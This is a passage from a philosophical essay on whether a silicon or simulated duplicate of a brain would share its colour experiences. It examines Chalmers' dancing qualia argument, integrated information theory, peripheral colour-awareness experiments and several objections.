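Chalmers grants that digestion and flight depend on more than organization, and he can say the same about heating without giving up his claim about experience. Harnad objects that the computer has the wrong causal structure, that of hardware executing an algorithm. But the stored numbers for N and its neighbours do affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons. The stored positions of simulated planets also affect one another in the same pattern as real planets, but they lack mass and motion. The analogy therefore leaves open whether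 a red experience depends on the pattern alone or on something that corresponds to mass. Chalmers uses the dancing qualia argument to show that it depends on the pattern, but Harnad thinks that argument assumes its conclusion.

Harnad also points out that a program can't look at an apple unless something turns light into numbers, which no program can do by itself. Chalmers can accept this, since his definition of organization includes inputs and outputs, and his silicon brain keeps converters at its edges. But Harnad doubts that engineers could separate a brain into a sensory edge and a computing core. He thinks sensing and moving make up most of the activity throughout the brain, and he expects that a machine able to do everything a person can do would be only partly computational.

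### The causal structure of the hardware

Integrated information theory gives a more specific reason to distinguish a program from a network of chips. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, which identifies experience with a kind of information that a physical system has because of how its parts affect one another. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) explains how the version of the theory current at the time measures this information. A system's present state makes some of its past and future states more probable than others, and the more it shifts these probabilities, the more information the system has. The integrated information is the amount lost when the theorist divides the system in the way that loses the least.

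A digital camera may contain thousands of light sensors, but dividing them loses nothing because they don't affect one another, whereas dividing a brain loses a great deal. The calculation doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so the theory doesn't rule out conscious silicon. It also doesn't depend on the system's outward behaviour, so, as Moon and Pae point out, there could be perfect functional equivalents of human beings with no experience.

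In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) describe how Graham Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, applied the theory to ordinary computers in 2024. They concluded that a computer can simulate another system with full functional equivalence yet lack the experience that the theory assigns to the original. They analysed the physical units of the hardware, not the simulated units. The wiring between a computer's memory and its processor stays the same whether the program simulates Ruth, a dog or the weather. On this view, chips connected like Ruth's neurons might have her experiences, but a program that simulated those chips would not.

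Chalmers very much doubts that sending everything through one processor could remove consciousness. If Tononi is right, Chalmers says, then Tononi has merely discovered that consciousness requires a parallel functional organization, with many parts working at once, and people who wanted to upload their minds could use parallel machines. Chalmers says something similar about theories on which consciousness needs quantum computation.

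This reply protects the idea that a brain's material doesn't matter, but the simulated neurons appear to satisfy Chalmers' definition of sharing Ruth's organization, even though they share a processor. If the program lacks her experience, organizational invariance is false as he stated it, and he would have to add a condition about how the parts bring about their effects. The same switch would then be a problem for Tononi's theory, because moving Ruth from a parallel circuit to a program could change or remove part of her visual experience without affecting what she says or does.

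### An organization of the system's own

Kanai and Ma think it is a mistake to start from a computer's hardware units, because dividing the machine that way is itself an outside observer's choice. They propose that if experience depends on computation, that computation must be intrinsic to the system, meaning that its states are real distinctions in the machine that affect what happens next, rather than labels an observer assigns.

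They illustrate this with a system of two parts, x and y, each of which can be 0 or 1. At each moment x takes y's previous value. Part y takes x's previous value, reversed if the input was 1. The output is the value of x. After a single input of 1, the system runs as follows.

| Moment | Input | x (output) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
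| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a system whose two parts send signals to each other, an input keeps passing back and forth between them. For inputs up to some fixed length, engineers could get the same outputs from a chain that has a separate pair of parts for each moment and sends signals only forward. They could also use a table that lists the correct output for every history of inputs. No test of inputs and outputs within that length would distinguish the three systems.

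An engineer could tell the original, the chain and the table apart by intervening on their inner parts. In the original, holding y at 0 from moment 2 onwards silences the output from moment 3. In the chain, she would have to hold a different part at each moment to get the same effect. The table has no part that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma therefore require a duplicate to match both the original's outputs and its responses to interventions on its inner parts.

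The program that simulates N looks like a good candidate. The same region of memory stands for N in every round, and holding N's entry at 0 would change the later states of the simulation just as silencing the neuron would change Ruth's brain. But Kanai and Ma don't claim that ordinary computers pass. They say that the answer depends on the details of the hardware and the program, and admit that they have no rule for choosing the level of detail at which to compare two systems. Integrated information theory has such a rule, which allows experience only at the level where integrated information is greatest. Kanai and Ma leave open whether one machine could have experience at more than one level.

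Their main theorem is that if experience depends only on intrinsic organization, two systems that share this organization have the same experiences. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem doesn't show that colour depends on such organization, but it makes clear that someone who calls the program "just a simulation" has to identify a feature of Ruth's brain that matters to the colours she sees and that the program lacks.

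### Pelczar's spreadsheets

Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as those of Ruth's brain has the same experiences as Ruth, as a matter of natural law, whatever its inner workings. He locates these inputs and outputs in the neurons at the edge of the brain that exchange signals with the body, so a paralysed person still qualifies. On his view, even the enormous table of answers, which Chalmers excludes, would see red.

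Pelczar reaches this conclusion by adapting the dancing qualia argument. He imagines Blocky, whose brain is exactly like yours except that an automated Excel workbook does the work of his visual cortex. The workbook looks up each incoming pattern of signals and sends the rest of the brain whatever your visual cortex would have sent. A switch then exchanges his workbook for your natural cortex. Blocky believes throughout that the colours he sees aren't changing, and Pelczar thinks a sane, sober person couldn't be wrong about so large a change, so the colours must stay the same. After the switch, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was, so he must see the colours you saw. He must therefore have seen the same colours when he had the workbook.

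This is awkward for Chalmers, because a table can send the rest of Ruth's brain the right signals just as well as a chip can. To exclude tables from the argument, Chalmers would have to say that some of a person's beliefs about her colours depend on the wiring inside the replaced circuit. Then swapping in the workbook could change what Blocky believes without changing anything he says.

Pelczar argues separately that beliefs depend only on the brain's inputs and outputs. In his example, surgeons switch a deep part of the brain from the state that normally goes with believing something to the state that goes with disbelieving it, and rewire its connections so that nothing else changes. He says the person has not changed her mind, because the usual link between that part's state and her belief holds only while the part has its usual effects.

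He needs this argument most when he moves from Blocky to a brain made entirely of spreadsheets. Blocky still has an ordinary brain outside his visual cortex, which can plausibly hold his beliefs about colour. The complete workbook has no ordinary brain tissue, so it has beliefs only if inputs and outputs are enough for belief. Readers who find a seeing spreadsheet absurd may count this against the switching argument, and so trust it less when it concerns chips. If Pelczar is right, though, what Ruth's program sees doesn't depend on how the disputes over processors and hardware are resolved.

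### What neurons do with their chemistry

The philosophers Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith question whether anything made of silicon could have the same function as a neuron. According to Pelczar's summary of her 2022 paper, Cao holds that only biological material can carry out the functions that some mental properties require. Unlike Block, she thinks biology matters only because of the functions it makes possible.

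Firing is only part of what a neuron does. Neurons also respond to hormones and to temperature, change their own connections, and exchange many chemicals with the cells around them. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through the membranes of nearby cells. A chip that only sent electrical signals at the right times would do none of this. If engineers added each missing effect, they might build something very like a living cell.

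Chalmers' principle of organizational invariance is conditional, as he points out, so it could be true even if no silicon system can share Ruth's organization. But the principle doesn't imply anything about whether a computer that lacks her organization sees red, blue or nothing. A company that claimed to have uploaded Ruth could cite Chalmers in support only if it also showed that its machine matched her brain in enough detail.

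The chemistry is a bigger obstacle for a chip among living cells than for a complete program, because the chip has to supply its neighbours with real nitric oxide. In a complete simulation the neighbours are also numbers, so the program only needs more numbers to represent the gas, and rules for how it spreads and what it affects. Someone who agrees with Cao can still ask whether a manageable set of numbers would capture everything relevant, or whether the gas is like the heat of Harnad's furnace. Chalmers' case for the program depends on a series of mixed systems, so trouble with the chips would weaken it too.

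A digital model is unlikely to match a brain exactly, since many quantities in a brain vary continuously. Kanai and Ma address this with a second conditional result. It assumes that a difference of size d in organization changes experience by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. If L is 2, a mismatch of 0.01 changes experience by at most 0.02. The duplicate might then see a slightly different red, but not blue. Nobody knows whether this assumption is true, or how to measure either difference.

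### What experts think is possible

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other 4 claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked how likely it was that one is possible in principle, and also asked about particular types of system.

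| Possible in principle | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any digital mind | 90% | 86.4% |
| A conscious brain simulation | 88% | 81.3% |
| A conscious machine-learning system | 70% | 64.7% |
| Another type, such as brain-inspired hardware | 85% | 76.4% |

The first row comes from 66 answers, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. Many participants based their confidence on a link between experience and functional organization, and some cited the gradual replacement of neurons. Others said that brain-inspired hardware might be a safer candidate than a simulation, because it more clearly reproduces the brain's functions, while a simulation arguably just simulates them.

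Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds plausible or important. They also cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind, but only 36 per cent accepted it or leaned towards it. Their own question was about having any experience at all, so a participant who answered 100 per cent could still believe that a simulation of Ruth's brain would see the apple as blue.

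## Whether anyone would notice the colours change

Anyone who expects a simulation of Ruth's brain to see the apple as blue must answer Chalmers' noticing principle, which says that a rational, attentive subject can notice a large change in her own experience. If the principle is true, a switch can't change Ruth's experience from red to blue while she looks at the apple without her noticing. Chalmers presents the principle as a fact about how minds actually work, so the mistakes of real people could count against it, and neurologists and psychologists have found some very large ones. Three researchers at Binghamton University instead accept the principle but deny that the switch would violate it.

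### Patients who believe they can see

People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas of the brain, but insist that they can see. They describe things that aren't there and make excuses for their mistakes. Chalmers thinks they probably have no visual experience. If he is right, they are more wrong about their own experience than Joe, the half-silicon spectator who would see pale pink and call it bright red.

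Mogensen uses Anton syndrome to challenge the fading qualia argument. If the chips removed only a spectator's visual experience and he went on describing the uniforms, he would resemble a patient with the syndrome. Chalmers then has to explain why this spectator is much less plausible than real patients.

Chalmers replies that the patients are not fully rational. Their illness has damaged the way they form beliefs, and such damage might also lead someone to believe that he is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, his beliefs follow from one another as well as anyone's do, and he doesn't invent things to cover his mistakes. Chalmers therefore claims only that a rational subject with unimpaired mental mechanisms can't be so wrong about his own experience. As Mogensen reports, Block argued in 2023 that Joe is impaired too, because the processes he uses to judge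 his experience are failing completely. Chalmers considers those processes healthy because they have the same functional organization as the original spectator's, but Block doubts that this justifies calling them healthy.

Joe also differs from the patients in a way that doesn't depend on what we count as an impairment. A patient with Anton syndrome can't pick the red apple out of a bowl of limes, and a doctor finds out that she is blind from failures like this. She has lost both her visual experience and her visual abilities, and kept only the belief that she can see. After the flip, Ruth would keep both the belief and the abilities. The syndrome is good evidence that a sincere belief about one's own experience can be badly wrong, but not that this can happen to someone whose visual system does everything it should.

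### Changes that healthy people miss

Healthy people overlook a great deal as well. In experiments on change blindness, researchers briefly interrupt a person's view of a scene and change part of it. Many people can't say what has changed, even when the change is large. Some have carried on a conversation after an interruption without noticing that they were talking to a different person.

Most of these cases fall outside the noticing principle because people usually miss changes in things they weren't attending to. The conversation case is harder to set aside, since the subject was looking at the other person the whole time. She may have been attending to what he said and not to his face, but it is hard to establish exactly what someone attends to while talking.

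Change blindness is also awkward evidence because experimenters change the scene, while the noticing principle is about changes in experience. *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020) describes a long dispute about how much people experience at a glance. Some researchers think people experience a scene in rich detail but can attend to, remember and report only a little of it. Others think people experience much less than they suppose. On the first view, a person's experience changes with the scene and she fails to notice. On the second, the detail that changed may never have been part of her experience, in which case she missed no change in it. But she still wrongly believes that she sees the whole scene in detail. On either view, healthy people are wrong about something important in their own experience.

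### Taking the colour away

Cohen and colleagues tested how much colour people notice as they look around. They gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and asked them to explore filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance, as they would in real life. Each scene lasted 20 seconds, and the first four stayed in full colour. In the fifth, the colour began to drain from the edges of vision after seven seconds. Five seconds later, everything outside a circle around the point where the person was looking was black and white. This circle followed the person's eyes for the remaining eight seconds. Colours kept their full strength only within 4 degrees of the point of gaze, and weakened steadily from there to the edge of the circle. (At arm's length, a degree is about a centimetre.)

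The experimenters then asked four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether anything was different about the colours. They counted a participant as unaware only if she answered no to all four and, after seeing the effect demonstrated, confirmed that she hadn't noticed it earlier. They tested four sizes of circle, with 40 people for each.

| Radius of the circle | Participants who noticed nothing |
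|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 30% |
| 17.5 degrees | 50% |
| 25 degrees | 65% |
| 32.5 degrees | 83% |

The smallest circle covers less than 5 per cent of the visual field, so almost a third of that group missed the loss of colour from nearly everything they could see. When the experimenters pointed out the grey edges, every participant could see them clearly and was astonished to have missed them, so poor eyesight does not explain the result.

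In a second experiment, 20 people who already knew about the effect watched for it and pressed a button when they saw it. The headset removed the colour over four seconds, kept it away for one second and restored it over two. Cohen and colleagues varied the size of the circle and found that people detected the loss half of the time when its radius was, on average, about 37.5 degrees. Attention made a large difference, since most people who weren't looking for the effect had missed it even with a smaller circle. But even people who were looking for it could miss grey at the far edges.

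These results don't directly show that anyone missed a change in their own experience. The participants' brains may have supplied the missing colour, so that the edges still looked colourful. If so, they misjudged the display but not how it looked to them. Metzger, Toscani and Valsecchi (2026) found that memory affects perceived colour more strongly away from the point of gaze. When people adjusted the colour of familiar objects until they looked grey, they shifted objects seen 10 degrees to one side further from their usual colour than objects they looked at directly, presumably because the remembered colour was still tinting what they saw. This falls far short of showing that memory can colour a whole street. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review of the research, treats how much of the visual world the brain fills in as an open question.

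Another possibility is that the edges of vision never look very colourful. In that case the participants' experience hardly changed when the colour disappeared, but they had wrongly believed all their lives that the edges looked colourful, a mistake rather like Joe's. The unresolved dispute over how much people experience is mainly about this part of vision. According to *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, people often overstate how weak colour vision is there.

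Chalmers would be most troubled if the edges looked colourful, then looked grey, and the participants failed to notice. They might instead have noticed the change and forgotten it before anyone asked. Cohen and colleagues think this unlikely, because earlier studies designed to separate the two explanations favoured a failure of awareness. But they admit that an experiment that relies on later reports may be unable to rule it out.

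Even so, the noticing principle would survive, since Chalmers restricts it to what the subject is attending to, as Ruth is attending to the apple, and the headset never changed the colour at the point of gaze. The experiments are more relevant to a gap he admits in his argument, that colours at the edge of vision might depend on what the brain is made of without anyone noticing. The gap may cover much more of vision than most people would guess. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people would notice other changes at the edge, such as a reversal of the colours. That would be closer to an inverted spectrum than removing the colour, though still not at the centre of attention.

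### What all these mistakes have in common

In all these cases, the change affects how the brain works and perhaps also what the person experiences. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, grey light replaced coloured light, so participants' eyes sent different signals to the brain, and a hint from the experimenter was enough to make them see the difference. When the surgeons flip Ruth's switch, though, the rest of her brain receives exactly the signals it would have received anyway. A hint can't help her, because she will respond to it just as she would if the apple still looked red.

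Chalmers' supporters can argue that this makes Ruth's case much harder to accept than the real ones. People who miss a change in a scene could have noticed it, and usually do once they know where to look, but Ruth couldn't notice the change however hard she tried.

An opponent can answer that it also makes Ruth's failure to notice the change easier to explain. Normally a person notices that a colour has changed because the change alters the signals that reach the parts of her brain responsible for judgement. The surgeons have kept those signals the same, so we would expect Ruth to notice nothing, whatever had happened to her experience. Similarly, in change blindness, an interruption hides the sudden flicker that would otherwise draw a person's attention to the change. The switch in Ruth's brain hides every other sign of the change as well.

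Evidence from real people can't settle this disagreement. Investigators discover that someone is wrong about her experience by finding something she does differently, such as failing to pick out the apple. They would never detect a mistake that made no difference to function, so the absence of recorded cases isn't evidence for the noticing principle.

The evidence in favour of the principle has the same limitation. Whenever people have noticed their colours change, as they do when they put on tinted glasses, their brains have also been working differently. These cases support the claim that an attentive person can notice a large change in experience when brain function also changes, but Chalmers needs the claim to hold when function stays the same.

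### CarboBob and SiliBob

The Binghamton objection is that nobody in the switching case has anything to notice. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) make it in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They accept most of what Chalmers says, including that it would be very implausible for one person's colours to dance before his eyes while he reported no change. But they argue that Chalmers hasn't shown that this would happen to anyone.

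Van Heuveln and colleagues imagine a subject called Bob. Surgeons have made a silicon copy of his whole visual cortex and installed a switch that connects either the copy or the original to the rest of his brain. When the original is connected, the working system is Bob's body and his whole biological brain, which they call CarboBob. When the copy is connected, the working system has the same body and the same remaining brain but a silicon visual cortex, and they call it SiliBob. For the sake of argument, they follow Chalmers in supposing that an apple looks red to CarboBob and blue to SiliBob.

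When Chalmers describes a case like this, he says "my" experience changes, or that red and blue dance before the system's "inner eye". Van Heuveln and colleagues think this wording makes the argument look stronger than it is. It suggests a small observer in the unreplaced part of the brain, who watches the colours the visual cortex sends and would see them change. But the rest of Bob's brain can't see anything without a visual cortex. The apple looks red or blue to a whole system, and the switch changes which system is working.

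Perhaps two subjects are taking turns. CarboBob sees red whenever he is connected and SiliBob sees blue whenever he is, so neither sees a colour change. When Bob says that the apple looks the same as before, whichever system is speaking is telling the truth.

For Van Heuveln and colleagues, the number of subjects depends on how we identify a subject. There are two if we go by material and one if we go by functional organization. They consider both criteria reasonable, but each favours one side of the dispute from the start. So they ask instead whether the newly connected system experiences any change when the switch flips, which can be asked without counting subjects.

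Whether anyone would notice depends on the difference between a change of experience and an experience of change. If Ruth looks at an apple and sees red, and then Bill looks at it and sees blue, their experiences differ, but nobody experiences the difference. The same can happen within one life. White walls might look slightly yellower to a man at seventy than they did at twenty, without his ever experiencing the change. Van Heuveln and colleagues accuse Chalmers of confusing the two. They say he shows that the connected system's experience is different after the flip, and then assumes that some system experiences this difference.

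### Three reasons why SiliBob sees no change

Van Heuveln and colleagues also argue that the newly connected system would not experience a change. They offer this as a separate claim, so a reader could reject it and still think Chalmers' argument has a gap.

Their main reason concerns memory. To experience a change of colour, they argue, SiliBob has to compare how the apple looks now with how it looked before. If the brain stored past colour experiences, SiliBob could retrieve CarboBob's red and see that it differs from the blue in front of him. But on Chalmers' own view, an experience accompanies a physical state rather than being one, so the brain can't store the experience itself. Van Heuveln and colleagues propose that recalling a colour reactivates some of the mechanisms used to see it, and that this renewed activity gives rise to the remembered colour. They say there is psychological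 evidence for this.

SiliBob would then recall the apple with his silicon visual cortex. He has the same information about the last few seconds as CarboBob would have had, so he remembers looking at an apple. But the circuit that makes the apple look blue to him now also makes it blue in his memory, so as far as he can tell, the apple has never changed colour.

They then imagine a more drastic operation in which, each time someone flips the switch, a machine instantly copies Bob's entire brain in the other material and destroys the old one. The new silicon brain is just as it would have been if the machine had built it from scratch and CarboBob had never existed, so it would be strange if SiliBob experienced a change from CarboBob's red. They add that the same holds if the machine replaces Bob's whole body.

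The last argument combines these ideas to conclude that SiliBob doesn't experience a change just after the flip. If he did, some physical state of his would have to correspond to that experience. But his physical state is the same as it would have been if he had been connected all along, and in that case he would have experienced no change.

Chalmers can accept this conclusion, because he also says that the subject notices nothing when the switch flips, and he considers that absurd. He connects a change of experience to an experience of change through the noticing principle, which holds that an attentive subject should be able to notice a large change in her experience. The accusation that he simply confuses the two therefore seems unfair.

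The argument about memory is more damaging. If a change in someone's experience also altered her memory to match, she might miss the change without being irrational or inattentive. Van Heuveln and colleagues say they accept Chalmers' premise, but they are in effect asking him to restrict it to people whose memory of the earlier colour survives the change.

### Whether it is still Ruth

Chalmers limits how much of the brain the switch controls so that flipping it won't create a new person. The machine that replaces the entire brain far exceeds this limit, so that case doesn't count against his argument.

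Van Heuveln and colleagues think that replacing the whole brain and replacing only the visual cortex are alike in every way that matters, because if the cortex is responsible for the difference in colour, the colours change in exactly the same way in both operations. Even if this is true of what the system sees, the two operations may differ in their effect on who sees it. People who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex do not become someone else, and they usually report the loss themselves. If the switch controls a small colour area in Ruth's brain, the neurons behind her headache, her mood and her memory of breakfast keep working when it is flipped, so it would be odd to say that a new subject sees the apple while the old one still has the headache.

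So the limit makes it reasonable to think that Ruth is the same subject before and after the flip, at least if colour depends on a small enough area. Bob's case is less clear, because the visual cortex is a large part of the brain. But the limit doesn't resolve the point about memory. A person can remain the same subject and still lose the ability to compare her present experience with a past one, as happens when people forget. If Ruth now recalls the apple with the silicon circuit, she will remember it as blue, whether or not she is the person who saw it as red.

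### Where the remembered colour comes from

Some evidence suggests that people notice missing colour partly through memory. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation, describes an experiment in which 12 people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Later, just before turning their heads towards part of a scene, six of them saw the neighbouring part and six saw plain grey. On the last trial, the view they turned to had colour only in a central circle. The group that had seen the neighbouring part commented on the grey edges on 33 per cent of trials, and the other group on none. This is weak evidence because each group had only six people. It fits the idea that people detect a loss of colour by comparing what they see with what they expect, but it doesn't show which circuits the brain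 uses to recall a colour.

The effect of the flip on Ruth depends on which circuits those are.

| What gives the remembered apple its colour | Ruth sees | Ruth remembers | What she gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| the circuit that the surgeons switch | blue | blue | how the apple looked before the flip |
| neurons that they leave alone | blue | red | whether the two colours match |
| nothing, because she keeps only the information that it was "red" | blue | no colour | whether its look has changed |

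Van Heuveln and colleagues have the first row in mind. In that case Ruth's mistake is milder than Joe's. She is right that the colour she sees matches the colour she remembers, and wrong only about the past. People often misremember colours, though seldom so completely or so soon after looking at them. Chalmers could still find it implausible that a rational person should be wrong about how an apple looked half a second ago. But Ruth's judgement about the past can only be as good as her memory, which the surgeons have altered. The noticing principle is therefore less convincing here than in a case where she is wrong about the present.

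Their explanation fails in the second row. Ruth has a blue experience of the apple in front of her and a red memory of the same apple, and she judges that they match. She is mistaken about two things in her mind at the same time, which is close to Joe's mistake and just as hard to believe. Even if remembered colours are faint, a faint red is quite unlike blue, so the clash should still be obvious.

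In the third row, Ruth compares what she sees with a stored record, as she might check a paint against the name on an old receipt. Her present state has the same function as a red experience, so it fits the record. She misses the change because the record never included how the apple looked. This also explains her failure, but it wouldn't reassure Chalmers, because it implies that people generally can't tell whether the colours they see are the same as a moment ago.

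Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that the relevant mechanisms must be in the visual cortex, since otherwise CarboBob and SiliBob would not see different colours. This shows where the difference in seeing comes from, but to show that remembered colours change too, they need the same circuit to determine both. They say only that remembering uses *some* of the mechanisms of seeing. Replacing the whole visual cortex makes it more likely that the switch affects both, but Chalmers can choose a smaller circuit. If one circuit determines how colours look when a person sees them and plays no part in recalling them, he can install the switch there, and Ruth will be in the second row. If the brain uses the same circuits for seeing and recalling colours, the switch will affect both wherever he puts it. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on neuroscience, as does the size of the small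 inversions that Chalmers' argument fails to exclude.

Pelczar defends his own version of the dancing qualia argument, and his 2008 paper *On an argument for functional invariance* cites van Heuveln and colleagues' paper. His later example of Blocky is open to the same doubt. Blocky's visual cortex is an Excel workbook, which surgeons exchange for a natural one. Pelczar relies on Blocky's steady belief that his colours aren't changing. But if Blocky recalls earlier colours with whichever visual cortex is connected, he would keep that belief even if his colours were changing.

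### A flip within a single moment

If the flip is quick enough, Ruth may not need to recall anything to experience it. People seem to see a hand wave, or a traffic light change, without first remembering how things were a moment before. Suppose that such an experience lasts a short time, and that the surgeons flip the switch in the middle of it. The earlier part would depend on neurons and the later part on chips, so the experience would run from red to blue. Ruth would experience a change while judging that the colour was constant. Van Heuveln and colleagues' last argument doesn't exclude this, because it is about SiliBob's physical state just after the flip, and an experience spread over time would depend on what both circuits did throughout it.

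Philosophers disagree about whether experience is spread out in this way. On a rival account, a person experiences movement at a single instant by combining the present scene with a trace of the one just before. The silicon circuit has been receiving the same signals as the neural one all along, so it already holds this trace. If the trace takes its colour from the circuit that holds it, then just after the flip Ruth has a blue experience with a blue trace, and nothing seems to change. A quick flip therefore defeats the objection if experience is spread out over time, but not if the rival account is right.

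Zuboff's case of the half-replaced visual cortex involves neither memory nor change over time. If Ruth were in that condition and the chips produced blue, a large apple in front of her would look half red and half blue, yet she would judge that it was the same colour all over. Van Heuveln and colleagues could try to extend their distinction by saying that a difference between two parts of an experience isn't an experience of difference. This is much less convincing than what they say about time, because CarboBob has gone by the time SiliBob sees blue, whereas Ruth sees both halves of the apple at once.

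Their objection therefore lets an opponent of Chalmers accept a switch that changes Ruth's whole visual field, provided that her colour memories change with it, but not a switch that changes only half of the field. To avoid that case, he could deny that replacing half of the visual cortex would change the colours on only one side. A biological theorist who accepts Mogensen's neural holism can say this, because on that view a brain with a small silicon part keeps all of its original experience. But he would then expect both halves of the apple to look red.

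## Whether the argument begs the question

Many critics say that Chalmers begs the question by relying on the noticing principle. He needs the principle to hold when a person's experience of colour changes while her brain keeps working in exactly the same way, and nobody has ever observed such a case.

An argument begs the question if it rests on a premise that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. Suppose a woman is undecided about organizational invariance and thinks Ruth's duplicate might see the apple as red or as blue. If she would have to accept that colour experience follows function before she could accept one of Chalmers' premises, his argument can't help her decide. Its conclusion could still be true. *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance"*, for example, allows that the principle may be correct and denies only that his thought experiments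 support it.

### The premises one at a time

Chalmers supposes that Ruth sees the apple as red and her silicon duplicate sees it as blue, in order to refute that supposition. His dancing qualia argument then has six premises.

1. A line of functional isomorphs leads from Ruth to her duplicate, and at each jump surgeons replace another tenth of the brain.
2. At least one jump changes the colour noticeably.
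3. If surgeons give the subject just before that jump a copy of the silicon circuit responsible for it, and switch her over to that circuit, she has the colour experience of the subject just after the jump.
4. She is the same subject before and after the switch.
5. She forms no judgement that the colour has changed.
6. A rational, attentive subject can notice a large change in her own experience.

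The first five premises imply that someone stares at an apple while its colour changes and cannot notice. The sixth, the noticing principle, rules this out, so the supposition must be false.

Someone undecided about whether the duplicate sees the same colours as the original can accept that a series of isomorphs connects the two, because that claim concerns only how the systems work and what they are made of. She can also accept that if the original sees red and the duplicate sees blue, at least one of the ten steps between them must change the colour noticeably, since ten unnoticeable differences don't add up to the difference between red and blue.

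Premise 3 looks more suspicious because it is about what someone experiences, but to accept it, the undecided woman only has to believe that physically similar brains have similar experiences. Biological theorists believe this too. Once the surgeons have flipped the switch, the subject is physically like her neighbour in the line, apart from an idle neural circuit. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) raises a small doubt about whether the installation might itself affect the subject's colours, since a brain with a switch and two parallel circuits isn't organized like a brain without them. He sets this doubt aside, and Chalmers has an answer to it. The surgeons can isolate the spare circuit completely until they need it, so it plays no part in her processing before then.

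Premise 4 is reasonable if the switch controls a small enough part of the brain, though van Heuveln and colleagues would dispute it if the switch controlled the whole visual cortex.

Premise 5 assumes both that the rest of the brain works as it would have without the flip and that judgements depend entirely on how the brain works. The surgeons guarantee the first, but it rules out a new judgement only if the second is also true. *Fading qualia*, an essay on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga, points out that Chalmers can't accept the second for every judgement, because he thinks a judgement about one's present experience can have that experience as a part. When Ruth thinks "the apple looks like *this*", her experience supplies what "this" stands for, so the thought would be about red before the flip and about blue afterwards. Such judgements would depend entirely on how the brain works only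 if the colours she sees did too, and assuming that would beg the question.

The essay also suggests that Chalmers could repair the argument with a weaker claim, that function determines Ruth's judgements about whether her colours have changed. The undecided woman has some reason to grant this, because otherwise Ruth could think "it just changed" without the thought affecting anything else in her mind, even her memory of having had it.

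She therefore has her own reasons to accept the first five premises, or at least to take them seriously. Whether the argument begs the question depends on the noticing principle.

### Neurons and chips

Two common versions of the charge target other parts of the argument, and both fail. According to one, Chalmers assumes that replacing a single neuron changes nothing, then repeats the step until no neurons are left. That would be the mistake in the puzzle of the heap, but his argument doesn't use this premise. He supposes that the replacements *do* change the colour, and he spaces the systems far enough apart that at least one of the changes is large.

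Another objection is that Chalmers assumes silicon can do a neuron's job. But organizational invariance applies only to systems that share an organization, so it doesn't depend on whether silicon can do that job. Chalmers could run the same argument with any two materials that can support the same organization.

### What counts as a healthy mind

Chalmers limits the noticing principle to rational subjects. He defends the fading qualia argument in a similar way, by saying that Joe, the half-silicon spectator, has no "functional pathology". Block disagrees, saying that Joe's pathology is one of the conditions that make introspection unreliable. Schwitzgebel quotes this remark with approval.

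A spring balance marked in kilograms illustrates their disagreement. It has been accurate for years on Earth, but on the moon a six-kilogram bag of flour pulls the pointer down only to the one-kilogram mark. The spring is undamaged and stretches as far as it always has for a given pull, but the balance no longer does its job of showing how much flour there is. We could call it healthy because its parts are in order, or unhealthy because its readings are wrong.

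Chalmers judges Joe's health by how his parts work, and they work exactly as the original spectator's do. By that standard Joe is healthy whatever he experiences, and so is Ruth after the flip. So their health is no reason to think they are right about their experience. We could instead require that a healthy mind also judge its own experience correctly. Healthy subjects would then be right about their experience by definition, but we couldn't tell whether Joe was healthy without first knowing what he experiences.

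Rationality doesn't provide the missing reason either. *Fading qualia* uses the example of a person whose brain was moved to a vat last night and now gets its usual signals from a machine. She is wrong about almost everything around her, but she is as rational as she was yesterday because she still draws sensible conclusions from her evidence. So if rational people can't be badly wrong about their own experience, there must be some special connection between rationality and experience. Functionalists can explain this connection because they think functional states determine both. Someone undecided about functionalism can't rely on that explanation without assuming functionalism is true.

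She might instead think that people are directly aware of their experiences, as they are not of their surroundings. That would be a good reason to trust Ruth about how the apple looks to her now. It is a weaker reason to trust her when she says that it looks the same as before, because she is comparing a colour she is aware of with one she can only remember. (It would count for more in Zuboff's case of the half-replaced visual cortex, where both colours are present at once.)

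Block's charge therefore stands, but it doesn't refute Chalmers. It shows that he needs a reason to trust the subject, beyond calling her rational and unimpaired, when her function stays the same and her experience supposedly changes.

### Two ways of noticing

Harnad objects to how Chalmers uses the word "notice". He quotes a passage in which Chalmers says that noticing should be defined functionally, and that the subject then can't notice anything when the switch flips. Chalmers adds that noticing defined some other way would be a "thin event", because it couldn't change the system's processing and the subject could never mention it.

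Harnad replies that noticing feels like something. The dispute is about whether the right organization is enough to produce feeling, so Chalmers can't assume that noticing is only a matter of organization. Harnad also thinks "thin" is misleading, because an event with no effects might still make an enormous difference to the person, as great as the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing.

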